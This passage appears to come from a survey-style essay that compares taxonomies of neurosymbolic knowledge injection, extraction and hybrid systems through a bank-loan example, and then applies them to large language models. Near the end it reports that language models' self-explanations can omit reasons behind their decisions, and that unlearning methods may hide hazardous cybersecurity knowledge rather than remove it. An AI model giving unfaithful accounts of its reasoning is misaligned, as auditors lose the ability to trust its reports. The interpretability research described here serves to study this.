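After 100 examples, the agent performed half as well as it did after the full set of about 50,000. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge, because Kondylidis and colleagues also chose the order of the examples carefully and used a method designed to learn from few of them. The arrays may make the agent less likely to make a bad substitution, such as replacing salt with sugar, but they don't prevent it.

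FoodOn's categories become numbers by a fixed formula. TransE learns its numbers instead. It adjusts its arrays for entities and relations so that

$$\text{head} + \text{relation} \approx \text{tail}$$

for each fact in a knowledge graph. The smaller the distance between the two sides, the more plausible the fact. Suppose Turin is at (0, 0), Piedmont at (1, 0) and Italy at (2, 0), and the relation "is in" is the array (1, 0). Turin plus "is in" gives Piedmont, and Piedmont plus "is in" gives Italy, so both facts fit perfectly.

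For the missing fact "Turin is in Italy", the sum is (1, 0), which is a distance of 1 from Italy. If Japan is at (9, 5), Italy is a much better candidate. TransE can suggest new facts in this way, but it does not enforce the rule that a place inside a region is also inside the region's country. If *h* + *r* = *m* and *m* + *r* = *t*, then *t* = *h* + 2*r*. The third fact, *h* + *r* = *t*, holds exactly only if *r* is zero, and then all three places have the same array.

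Training can even work against the missing fact. TransE compares each fact in the graph with a corrupted copy, in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail. It then minimises

$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma + d(h+r,\,t) - d(h'+r,\,t')\right)$$

where *d* is distance, *h*′ and *t*′ come from the corrupted copy, and γ is the margin by which the real fact should win. One possible corruption of "Turin is in Piedmont" is "Turin is in Italy". It is true, but because the graph lacks it, training treats it as false.

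The loan rule itself does not fit into such a graph, because a triplet can't express a condition. The bank could store (Ben, has, income), (Ben, has, savings) and (Ben, receives, approval), and likewise for every other past customer. The arrays might then reflect that people with an income and savings tend to get approval, but the bank could also have learned this from its ordinary files. If the first two facts both fit perfectly, "income" and "savings" must also both lie at Ben + has, so they have the same array and TransE can't distinguish them. Using two different relations would avoid this.

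### Why so many methods have two labels

TransE is one of the many injection methods with two strategy labels in the 2024 table, in its case embedding and guided learning. The pairs are distributed as follows:

| Labels | Methods (at least) |
|---|---|
| Embedding and guided learning | 24 |
| Structuring and guided learning | 16 |
| Embedding and structuring | 1 |

All but one of these pairs include guided learning. One reason is that almost any neural network learns by minimising a loss, so the label depends on whether that loss refers to the injected knowledge. TransE's loss does, because it consists of distances for facts in the graph. The same is true of an earlier method that Bordes and colleagues published in 2011, which also learns arrays from a knowledge graph, but the table lists that method under embedding alone.

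Changing one parameter would give KBANN a second label. The table lists it under structuring only, which is correct for the version that Towell and Shavlik tested. In that version, λ, the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the initial weights, was zero. If λ had been nonzero, the loss would have depended on the rules, and KBANN would have needed the guided-learning label too.

The difference between embedding and structuring is also small. The fifth input of the loan predictor is 1 when an applicant has both an income and savings, which is almost exactly what KBANN's unit computes. The method is embedding if a program computes this number before passing the application to the network, and structuring if a frozen unit in the first layer computes it. The rest of the network receives nearly the same information either way.

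The strategies are still useful despite these overlaps. Someone who cannot change an existing network's layout, for example, needs to know that structuring changes the layout and guided learning does not. Giving one method two labels helps with this, as long as the labels are used consistently across the table.

### Sorting by point of entry

Other surveys classify methods by where the knowledge enters. *Informed Machine Learning*, by von Rueden and colleagues, distinguishes four places: the training data, the set of predictors that training can choose from, the learning algorithm, and the finished predictor. Knowledge built into a network's layout enters at the second place, and knowledge expressed as a loss enters at the third. One could also separate the features that describe each example from the examples themselves.

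*Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI* (Wang, Yang and Wu, 2022) calls one of its four dimensions "knowledge embedding". The other three are how the neural and symbolic parts fit together, how a method represents knowledge, and what the method is for. In the 2024 scheme, "knowledge embedding" is a single category, so readers comparing the two surveys must check which meaning applies.

| Method | Strategy in the 2024 scheme | Point of entry |
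|---|---|---|
| KBANN | structuring | layout and starting weights |
| Semantic loss | guided learning | loss |
| Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz | structuring and guided learning | final layer and loss |
| Food categories of Kondylidis and colleagues | embedding | features |
| Convincing fakes written by a loan officer | embedding | training examples |
| TransE | embedding and guided learning | training examples |
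| Overriding a finished predictor's decisions | none | finished predictor |

Sorting by point of entry separates two methods that the 2024 scheme combines under embedding. Food categories add columns to the data, while the loan officer's fake examples add rows. If the bank adds columns, it has to look up the extra facts about every new applicant for as long as it uses the predictor, whereas it needs the extra rows only during training.

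It also covers the last method in the table. Suppose the bank buys a finished predictor and adds a line of code that approves anyone with an income and savings. This changes how the system reaches its decisions, so it arguably meets Ciatto and colleagues' definition of injection. But none of their three strategies covers it, because all three inject knowledge before or during training. The added formula may be identical to the final step that a designer builds into a network from the start, but a network trained with that step in place can adapt to it.

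The 2024 scheme classifies knowledge-graph methods better, which is a considerable advantage because so many injection methods start from a knowledge graph. TransE uses the facts in the graph as its training examples, so a scheme based on point of entry groups it with the loan officer's fake examples and makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary learning from data. The 2024 scheme's embedding label shows that the method turns symbolic facts into arrays, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse those arrays in another predictor.

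Both schemes have difficulty classifying starting weights, which are neither layout nor loss. Yet KBANN lost its advantage when Towell and Shavlik made these weights random. Scaraggi and colleagues mention a similar approach in reinforcement learning, where expert knowledge guides a warm-up phase that sets an agent's initial policy before the main training. A category for initialisation would cover both methods and make clear to users that later training may overwrite the knowledge.

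## Methods that different reviews label differently

Disputes over the words "pedagogical" and "decompositional" stay within extraction. Reviews also disagree about whether a method is extraction, injection or a hybrid, a system in which symbolic reasoning is part of computing each prediction. The table shows who gives which label to four methods:

| Method | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid | Other |
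|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | | Ciatto and colleagues (structuring); Stan and colleagues, in a comparison table | Stan and colleagues, in their main list | Ferrante and colleagues (constraint-based) |
| Logic Explained Networks | Ciatto and colleagues (pedagogical) | | Stan and colleagues | |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's counterfactual method | Stan and colleagues, now | Stan and colleagues, at first | | |
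| Semantic loss | | Ciatto and colleagues (guided learning); Stan and colleagues | | |

The same method can appear under different dates in the bibliographies. *Logic Explained Networks* appeared online in 2021 and in a journal in 2023, and the 2026 review cites the journal version. Logic Tensor Networks date back to 2016, but the 2026 review cites a fuller account that Badreddine and colleagues published in 2022.

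### Logic Tensor Networks

A Logic Tensor Network turns logical formulas into arithmetic. A statement such as approve(x) is a neural network that takes an applicant's numbers and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The words "and" and "implies" become functions of those degrees. One common choice is

$$a \text{ and } b = ab, \qquad a \text{ implies } b = 1 - a + ab$$

For example, a rule might be that applicants with income and savings are approved. If the degrees of truth for one applicant are 0.9 for income, 0.8 for savings and 0.5 for approval, the two conditions together are true to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule is then true to degree 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64.

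"For every applicant" becomes a kind of average over *n* applicants:

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose the rule is true to degrees 1, 0.9 and 0.64 for three applicants. With *p* = 1, the combined degree is their average, 0.85. With *p* = 2 it falls to 0.78, and as *p* grows it approaches the lowest of the three, 0.64. Ferrante and colleagues warn that training can be sensitive to the choice of *p*.

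Training adjusts the networks to make all the formulas together as true as possible. Past cases are also written as formulas. For example, if the bank approved Anna, approve(Anna) should be true.

Each label in the table describes a real feature of the method. The formulas become a layer of arithmetic on top of the networks, which supports "structuring". Training also adjusts the networks to satisfy the formulas, so "guided learning" would fit at least as well. Stan and colleagues list the method as a hybrid under "differentiable logic layers" because the system calculates how true each formula is and can show the result to a user.

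Ferrante and colleagues first call the method constraint-based, because a developer uses it to state conditions that the networks' outputs must satisfy. Later in the same overview, they separate "fuzzy first-order systems" from constraint-based ones and reclassify the method as fuzzy first-order. The first label is based on what the formulas are for, and the second on the language they are written in.

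As shown earlier, the semantic loss also assigns this rule a probability of 0.64 for the same three numbers. The two calculations agree whenever the statements in a rule are independent and each appears only once. Yet Stan and colleagues call one method injection and the other a hybrid.

After training, one can query a Logic Tensor Network for how true a new formula is, for instance whether everyone with a guarantor gets approval. The semantic loss normally applies a pre-existing rule only during training, and an ordinary network then makes the predictions. That is probably why both reviews readily classify the semantic loss as injection. But a bank that trains a Logic Tensor Network and then keeps only the approve(x) part is also using the rules only during training.

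### Logic Explained Networks

A Logic Explained Network, like the entropy method from the same family, predicts from named concepts and yields formulas after training. Ciravegna and colleagues propose two uses for such a network, which partly explain the labels reviews give it.

A Logic Explained Network can be used to explain another predictor. The bank could train one on the loan predictor's decisions and read off the rule "at least two of income, savings and guarantor". This is pedagogical extraction, because it needs only the predictor's decisions. But fidelity can drop at two steps. If the new network agrees with the old predictor on 95% of applications, and the formulas agree with the new network on 95%, the formulas may match the old predictor on only 90%.

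In the other use, the network is the predictor. The bank trains it on records of who repaid and uses it to make the decisions. The system provides an explanation by design, which is presumably why Stan and colleagues call it a hybrid.

The method does not seem to meet their definition of a hybrid, however, because the network computes its answer from weighted sums and the formulas come later. The entropy method's intensive-care rules make this visible: they disagreed with their network about one patient in five, which could not happen if the rules produced the predictions. (The 2026 review files the entropy method under neural decision trees, although it contains no tree.)

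The concepts are symbols, which is the best argument for "hybrid", but the loan predictor's inputs also have names, and nobody would call it a hybrid for that reason. When the input is a photograph, a first network does have to identify "black wings" before the second can predict the species, and Stan and colleagues accept active concepts as a built-in explanation.

Reading formulas off the finished network fits their definition of extraction better, because it leaves the network unchanged and returns something that has a clear meaning and approximates the network's behaviour. The 2024 label also needs a qualification. When the network is used to explain its own predictions, the entropy version adds up the network's weights to find the important concepts, so it is decompositional under the "even partially" clause.

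### A counterfactual method under rule extraction

Van Looveren and Klaise's method searches for a small change to an input that would change the predictor's decision. It uses typical examples of the other class, called prototypes, to keep the changed input realistic. For an applicant with an income and nothing else, it might find that the loan predictor would have approved the application if the applicant also had savings.

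Stan and colleagues originally listed the method under injection. They explain that this was a coding error in a table, at the boundary between counterfactual explanation and injection during training, and that the method injects nothing. They now list it under rule extraction, for which they set three conditions:

- The procedure leaves the predictor unchanged. The counterfactual search does.
- It returns a symbolic description whose predictions approximate the predictor's on a target distribution, meaning a chosen population of inputs. The search returns one altered application, which predicts nothing about anybody else.
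- The description has an explicit meaning that people can interpret. "With savings, you would have been approved" arguably has one.

The second condition is the problem, because turning the answer into a rule such as "applicants with an income also need savings" would wrongly refuse people with an income and a guarantor. The 2026 review counts local rules, which cover only some inputs, as rule extraction, so someone defending the rule-extraction label could shrink the target distribution to this one applicant. But then "refuse everyone" would also qualify as a faithful description, so the condition would exclude nothing.

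The correction therefore moved the method from a clearly wrong category to one that still doesn't fit. Leaving it out would have been more consistent, since Stan and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations in their background section as earlier techniques that other surveys cover, alongside LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of explaining single predictions.

### Kautz's six patterns

In a lecture published in 2022, the computer scientist Henry Kautz described six ways of combining neural and symbolic parts. His notation shows which part is in charge: square brackets mark a part that the other one calls when needed, a vertical bar marks a handover, and an arrow marks training. Stan and colleagues match each pattern to the closest of their own three families. The bank examples are new:

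| Pattern | How it works | Example at the bank | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | A language model reads a letter and writes a reply | none |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network | A rule program asks a network whether a payslip looks genuine | hybrid |
| Neuro ∣ Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a reasoner takes over | A network reads all the documents, then rules decide | hybrid |
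| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Rules shape the training, and the network then works alone | Rules label invented applications for training | injection |
| Neuro with "Symbolic" as a subscript | Rules become part of the network | A unit computes "income and savings" | injection |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner | An AI agent calls a program that checks bank policy | hybrid |

Extraction is not the closest family for any of Kautz's six types. Kautz sorts systems by architecture, and extracting rules from the loan predictor does not change its architecture. Stan and colleagues sort by when and how a system uses symbols, so the extracted rules determine how they classify the predictor. In their scheme, extraction can be added to several of the patterns, for example to explain the network that reads the documents.

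The two schemes also draw different distinctions. A network trained on rule-labelled applications and a network with a built-in rule unit are both injection in the 2026 review, but they follow different patterns. The label "hybrid" covers three patterns and doesn't show which part controls the system. This matters to the bank because a rule program in control can check the policy on every application, while an agent that decides when to call the policy checker may not call it at all.

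Ferrante and colleagues use Kautz's patterns to compare nine software frameworks. In six of them, a neural network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner. PYLON, which turns Python constraints into training penalties, is closest to the pattern with the arrow. Logic Tensor Networks are closest to the pattern with the subscript, so they would count as injection under the 2026 mapping. The probabilistic language Edward is also closest to the subscript pattern, though only in a broad sense.

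The mapping even lists "logic-tensor" layers as an example of injection. Yet just before presenting it, Stan and colleagues describe the same subscript pattern as a type of hybrid, with neuro-fuzzy rules, neural decision trees and differentiable logic layers as examples. The conflict over Logic Tensor Networks therefore extends beyond one paper. Those three groups contain about 60 of the 123 hybrid studies. Counting them as injection, as the mapping suggests, would raise injection from 71 studies to about 130 and make it by far the largest family. The finding that hybrids are the largest family therefore depends on which passage one follows.

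### Where the hybrid category begins

"After training" and "during training" describe when a method acts, but "in the architecture", which defines the hybrids, describes where the rule is. A rule can be in the architecture and also act during training. According to *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024), Speith similarly observed in a 2022 review of explainable AI taxonomies that they rest on different criteria and that some combine several. Speith proposed a unified taxonomy and argued that the choice of scheme should depend on the user's needs.

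Stan and colleagues do have a sensible rule for fuzzy methods. Fuzzy logic is injection when it only adds a penalty during training, and makes a hybrid when the finished model is itself a fuzzy reasoning system. One can extend this to other methods by asking what would happen if someone removed the symbolic part after training:

- With the semantic loss, the predictions stay the same, so it is injection.
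- With a network that hands facts to a set of rules, there are no more decisions, so it is a hybrid.
- With a Logic Explained Network, deleting the formulas changes no prediction, and the formulas did not exist before training ended. That points to extraction.
- With a Logic Tensor Network, the answer depends on the use. The approve(x) network can still make decisions without the formulas, but the system can no longer say how true a formula is.

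The test works less well when a rule is built into a network. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's final step raises the approval score to at least the lower of the income and savings scores. Removing this step changes predictions, so it counts as a hybrid by this test. But it fits Stan and colleagues' definition of injection equally well, because that definition includes architectural constraints that force a network to respect a rule. KBANN is even harder to classify, because training may have changed its rule units so much that nobody can tell whether the rule is still there to remove.

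Other reviewers set different limits on which methods to include. Michel–Delétie and Sarker count a method as neurosymbolic only if symbolic knowledge plays an active part, so they exclude methods that use a graph only to present an explanation. They also left out a paper that imposed rule-like fairness constraints during training, because they considered the integration too narrow. In the 2026 scheme, such constraints are a standard form of injection.

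### How often labels agree

Reviews could disagree because their definitions differ or because people apply the same definitions differently. Telling these causes apart would require having several people independently label the same papers using the same definitions, then measuring how often they agree.

Ferrante and colleagues report agreement of 80.6% on 633 titles and abstracts and 84.7% on 72 full texts. These figures concern which papers to include, not how to label them. They are also not simple percentages of matching decisions but values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

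$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most papers were easy to reject. Only 72 of the 633 passed the first round, and two people accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on about 20% of the 633. An alpha of 0.806 means the reviewers disagreed on about 4%. Deciding whether a paper describes open-source neurosymbolic software is probably easier than deciding whether its method is a hybrid, so these figures are weak evidence of how well reviewers would agree on labels.

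For the 2026 review by Stan and colleagues, two of the reviewers tested the coding form on 30 papers and refined the definitions together, and the third settled later disagreements. They don't report how many disagreements there were. Michel–Delétie and Sarker give no agreement figure either. They sorted about 34 papers by three common distinctions, such as whether an explanation covers one prediction ("local") or the whole model ("global"), and marked two or three papers as "ambiguous" on each. For the local–global distinction, "ambiguous" includes explanations that cover a group of inputs. Their table lists one paper on fake news under both "local" and "global". They also tried to apply the categories of an earlier survey by Wang and colleagues, but could not always tell which category a system belonged to.

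The 2026 review labels some papers twice, which allows a rough check of its consistency. Each paper appears in the lists that define the categories, and 34 also appear in tables of applications, from healthcare to robotics. Of these, 13 have the same label in both places, four have labels that partly overlap, and 17 have no label in common. A 2024 paper by Zhuo and colleagues on symbolic trees has all three labels, with extraction and injection in the lists and hybrid in the application table.

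For the 28 papers with exactly one label in each place, the results are:

| Label in the category lists | Extraction in the application tables | Injection in the application tables | Hybrid in the application tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Injection | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The labels match for 13 of the 28 papers, or 46%. Given how often each label occurs, chance alone would produce about 36%. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, is therefore

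$$\kappa = \frac{0.46 - 0.36}{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.16$$

which is close to no agreement. Familiarity with the papers does not seem to have helped much. Six of the ten key papers that the team had picked to tune its search are among the 34, and three of those six have conflicting labels.

Most of the disagreement involves the hybrid category. Of the 17 papers with no label in common, 15 are labelled "hybrid" in one of the two reviews. Eight papers are labelled extraction or injection in both reviews, and the labels match for six of them.

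The application tables are illustrations, in which "hybrid" may sometimes have its everyday meaning of a mixture. The 34 papers are not a random sample, and both labels for each paper came from one team rather than from two independent coders. Still, Stan and colleagues present their taxonomy as resolving common ambiguities, and they say they checked boundary cases by hand before using the counts. With this many conflicts left, a difference of a few percentage points between the families' shares means very little.

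## Applying the categories to large language models

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Choosing the next token is a classification task with tens of thousands of classes, so a language model formally counts as a predictor. Ciatto and colleagues also list transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, among the targets of injection.

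Suppose the bank replaces the loan predictor with a language model that reads an applicant's letter and writes a decision.

### Policies in plain English

The easiest way to give this model the policy "approve applicants with a steady income and savings" is to type it into the prompt above the letter. Ciatto and colleagues advise against injecting free text, but their only reason is that an algorithm has to process the knowledge, and a language model can process English. The policy also changes how the model arrives at its output, as their definition of injection requires. The timing fits less well, because they place injection in the early phases of building a predictor, while a prompt acts on a finished one.

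Consistency is harder to measure when a rule is written in plain English. A program can count how often decisions break a formal rule, but with the typed policy, someone has to decide whether a fruit picker who works every summer has a "steady" income. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same decisions.

The bank could also use a lending principle written in English during training. A second model would grade the first model's decisions against the principle, and training would reward good grades. Developers of language models use written principles in a similar way. This method resembles guided learning, except that the penalty depends on how the grading model interprets the text instead of on a formula. If that interpretation is wrong, training injects the error into the first model.

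Some systems start from formal knowledge and translate it into English. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one called FAOS, which writes relevant definitions from an industry's ontology (a formal description of its concepts and how they relate) into the prompt, by default in at most 2,000 tokens. A program can check the ontology for contradictions beforehand, but nothing forces the model to follow the English version. FAOS also uses the ontology to filter which software tools an agent can see. The paper calls both mechanisms "input-side coupling", but the definitions are a soft constraint, while the tool filter is much closer to a hard one because an agent can't easily call a tool it can't see.

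### Four categories from a survey of language models

Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, sort methods into four groups. In the formulas, *M* is the model, *x* the input and θ the model's weights:

| Category | What happens | Output | Closest strategy in the 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic injection | A search step *R* fetches text from a knowledge base *K* and adds it to the input | *M*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *K*); θ) | embedding, loosely |
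| Static embedding | Further training changes the weights by Δθ | *M*(*x*; θ + Δθ) | embedding, if the knowledge comes as training examples |
| Modular adapters | Training adjusts small added modules φ and leaves the original weights alone | *M*(*x*; θ, φ) | the same, despite the added structure |
| Prompt optimisation | A better-worded prompt *p* draws on what the model already knows | *M*([*p*, *x*]; θ) | none |

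Retrieved text meets the literal definition of embedding because the model's first step turns every token into an array of numbers. The applicant's letter meets it for the same reason, so when all input is text, the label no longer separates knowledge from ordinary data.

Song and colleagues call fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, "static embedding". One of their examples is PMC-LLaMA, whose developers continued training a general model on 4.9 million medical articles. This is closest to the loan officer's convincing fakes, which also supply knowledge as training examples. It is not guided learning, because the loss measured how well the model predicted the articles, with no reference to any rule. Song and colleagues use "embedding" to mean putting knowledge into the weights, while the 2024 scheme uses it to mean turning knowledge into input.

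Adapters change the network's layout, but they don't count as structuring in the 2024 sense because the new layout does not mirror the knowledge. An adapter trained on lending policies could have the same layout as one trained on cake recipes.

The bank's typed policy doesn't fit clearly into any of the four groups. It isn't dynamic injection, because nobody retrieved it, and it isn't prompt optimisation as Song and colleagues describe it, because the model did not already know the policy. It could be classed as retrieval in which the search always returns the same page.

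These groups are more useful for comparing the methods' practical drawbacks. According to Song and colleagues, retrieval doesn't require training the model but slows down its answers. Fine-tuning adds no computation when the model is running, but the bank would have to repeat it whenever the policy changed, and it can erase other things the model has learned. A bank that revises its lending rules every month would probably keep them as text.

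*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) divides the field differently, separating parametric methods, which put a document into weights, from representation-based ones, which use the key-value cache. This cache consists of the arrays that a model computes while reading and keeps in memory. Methods such as Cartridges prepare a compressed cache for a document once, and the model then loads it in place of the text. These methods are a better example of embedding than retrieval is, because the model receives the knowledge as arrays prepared in advance.

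### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes the task as a list of pairs, each with a query such as "The president of the US is" and the answer the model should give after the edit. Some methods locate the weights that seem to hold the fact, then change them.

The format fits the 2024 scheme well, since many such pairs amount to a triplet of subject, relation and object. The strategy doesn't fit, because changing chosen weights after training is neither a new layout nor a training penalty, and it adds nothing to the input. It most resembles the hand edit of the loan predictor. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also counts methods that don't change the weights as editing, such as storing the new fact in an external memory, so a user can't tell from the word "editing" whether the model itself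 has changed.

Anyone could check all sixteen of the loan predictor's decisions after the hand edit, but a language model can write too many different things for such a full check. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that any change to the weights inevitably affects other knowledge, including earlier edits.

### Restricting output with a grammar

Software can also limit what a language model writes. Suppose the bank's computer accepts only the words "approve" and "refuse". Before each token, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

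| First token | Probability from the model | Probability under the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 30% | 75% |
| refuse | 10% | 25% |
| Unfortunately | 60% | 0% |

The grammar guarantees the right format, but it may have changed the decision. If "Unfortunately" always led to a refusal, the unrestricted model would have refused this applicant 70% of the time. With the grammar, the model approves the applicant 75% of the time.

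A grammar can also encode the policy. Suppose the model must fill in a form with the fields "income", "savings" and "decision", in that order. If the first two are "yes", the grammar allows only "approve" in the third. This is a hard constraint, but it has the same weakness as Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's final step. If the model misreads a payslip and writes "no" for income, the policy doesn't apply. The order of the fields also matters. If the decision came first and the model wrote "refuse", the grammar would then have to stop it from reporting both an income and savings, even for an applicant who has them.

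Grammar restriction comes closest of all these methods to meeting Ciatto and colleagues' requirements for injected knowledge, because a grammar is a formal language and the output is certain to be consistent with it. However, grammar restriction fits none of their three strategies because it doesn't change the network, its training, or its input.

*Where Should Knowledge Enter?* (2026) has a category that fits grammars which intervene before every token, although its framework is for models that generate images and other media in repeated steps. Surface methods change the input before the model runs or the output afterwards. Parametric methods change the weights or architecture before the model runs. Trajectory methods change how each step leads to the next while the model is running, without changing the weights. A language model also works in steps, so such a grammar is a trajectory method.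 The bank's typed policy is a surface method.

In hybrid systems, the knowledge stays outside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate solver works out the answer. If the formula is malformed, the model receives the solver's error message and tries again. On several reasoning benchmarks, this did much better than asking the model directly. But the solver only reports an error when it cannot process a formula. If the model turns "income and savings" into "income or savings", the solver will reason correctly from the wrong policy and report no error.

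### Whether the injected knowledge has any effect

Anyone can read the knowledge that a prompt or a retrieved page gives a model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that the model's answer may not depend on that knowledge. Models often accept coherent evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, but they show confirmation bias when the evidence partly agrees with what they learned.

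The bank could test this by running the same letters with the policy, without it and with its opposite. If the decisions are the same in all three cases, the policy has no effect on them, even if every decision complies with it. A consistency score alone would not show this, because it counts violations but does not measure whether the policy prevented any.

Outputs can also mislead when the aim is to remove knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model could score well on a test of its answers and still hold the facts, which a later prompt or round of fine-tuning might bring back.

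### Extracting rules from a transformer

Pedagogical extraction still works in principle. The bank can describe all sixteen possible applications to the language model, record its decisions and fit a tree with ID3.

However, the tree describes the model only with a particular prompt. Rewording the instructions may change the model's decisions and therefore the tree. Sampling also limits fidelity. If the model approves a given applicant 70% of the time, a rule that always gives the same answer can agree with it on at most 70% of attempts.

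Useful rules are harder to get for real letters, because a banker would learn as little from a rule about single tokens as from one about single pixels. The rules need concepts such as "steady income", which must first be found in the letter. As with the bird photographs, the rules would not explain how that first step works.

Methods that read a network's internals have had the most success on networks with narrower tasks than large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* mentions NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, which extract rules that approximate a trained network's decisions. NeSyViT works on vision transformers that sort images into a fixed list of classes. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* cites work that recovered formulas for physical laws, including orbital mechanics from solar system data. The networks that yielded force laws had strong assumptions built in, much as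 NofM relied on networks built from experts' rules.

The same paper's survey found no general method that extracts rules, equations or graphs from a general-purpose model pretrained on tables or time series and then validates them. Most extraction methods were designed for tables, so for tables the type of data is evidently not the obstacle. Language models are a partial exception for single facts. For some relations, a simple linear calculation on the model's array for a subject recovers the object. This could yield triplets such as (Turin, is in, Italy), but a list of triplets is not a surrogate, because it doesn't give the model's answer to a new question.

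Extracting an automaton from a transformer is difficult because the model's memory grows with the text. The method for recurrent networks groups similar states, each a fixed-size array that summarises the sequence so far. A transformer can use every earlier token, so a researcher must first decide what counts as its state. A poor choice could merge histories that the model treats differently.

### When the model explains itself

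One can also ask a language model to describe its rule in plain text, a format that the 2024 definition of extraction allows. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* rejects this method because the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its behaviour.

Suppose the language model decides exactly as the old loan predictor did, approving anyone with at least two of income, savings and a guarantor. When asked how it decides, it writes, "I approve applicants who have an income and savings." That rule wrongly refuses the four possible applicants who have a guarantor and just one of the other two, so its fidelity is 75%. The bank may not notice, because the explanation is accurate for every applicant who has both an income and savings. To find the error, the bank would have to turn the explanation into a rule and test it on other applicants, as it would with any surrogate.

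Passing that test would still not show that the explanation matches the computation. The five-question ID3 tree agrees with the loan predictor on every application, even though the predictor adds up weights instead of working through a series of questions. Extraction requires only that the two behave the same. That is enough for predicting the next decision, but an auditor who asks whether the applicant's surname played any part wants to know about the computation, or at least about what would happen if the surname were different.

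Evidence from the internal representations of language models suggests that their written explanations can draw on only part of their processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point. They found a set of representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing, and internal reasoning that never appeared in the output. A model could therefore omit a reason it was able to report, and may have many others it could not report.

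Dismissing self-reports altogether would go too far. An October 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. A model with this ability could give some accurate explanations, but the bank still wouldn't know which ones were accurate.

### Reading neurons without getting rules

Researchers who study the inside of language models usually first find interpretable building blocks, called features, and then trace the circuits through which these features interact (Anthropic, 2025). Both steps use activations or weights, so this work is decompositional under the translucency criterion.

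Features can also come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which many researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Cammarata objects that this means studying a second model instead of the original. For extraction, it can also reduce fidelity, since the features may describe the autoencoder better than the language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the autoencoders' features, which weakens the case for training an autoencoder.

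The best measurements of how far one can get with neurons come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a short English description of each one they studied. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
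- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse, and putting the predicted activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This covers only strong activations.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

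These measure fidelity to single neurons rather than to the model's answers. The 95% also depends on which passages go into the test. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out would contain a firing.

HERETIC and DeepRED also begin by describing parts of a network, but they then substitute the descriptions into one another until only rules about the inputs remain. Neuron analysis usually stops before that step. It produces descriptions, together with circuits that show how some of the neurons produced particular outputs. Nobody can use these to predict from a new letter whether the model would approve the loan. The 2024 definition requires the extracted knowledge to work as a predictor, so most of this research does not count as extraction, even though it examines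 the network more closely than ECLAIRE does.

The main obstacle to the last step is size. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they examined raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that as models grow, the share of neurons needed for each token falls but the number rises. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest Gemma 3 model therefore has roughly 1.3 million neurons to describe.

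The way neurons combine adds to the problem. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as adding a fixed array, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. The choice of a single token is thus a bit like an oblique rule with 286,000 terms, most of which depend on earlier ones, compared with three terms in the loan predictor's oblique rule.

### One neuron as one symbol

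Several older extraction methods turn each unit of a network into a symbol or a rule. NofM, for example, assumes that a unit is almost fully on or off and stands for one thing. The recent findings support part of this. The rate of unrelated concepts in what neurons add is low, and Shone and Dunlap found in Part 1 that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. One vocabulary might therefore work for much of a network, whereas DeepRED has to work out new conditions for every layer.

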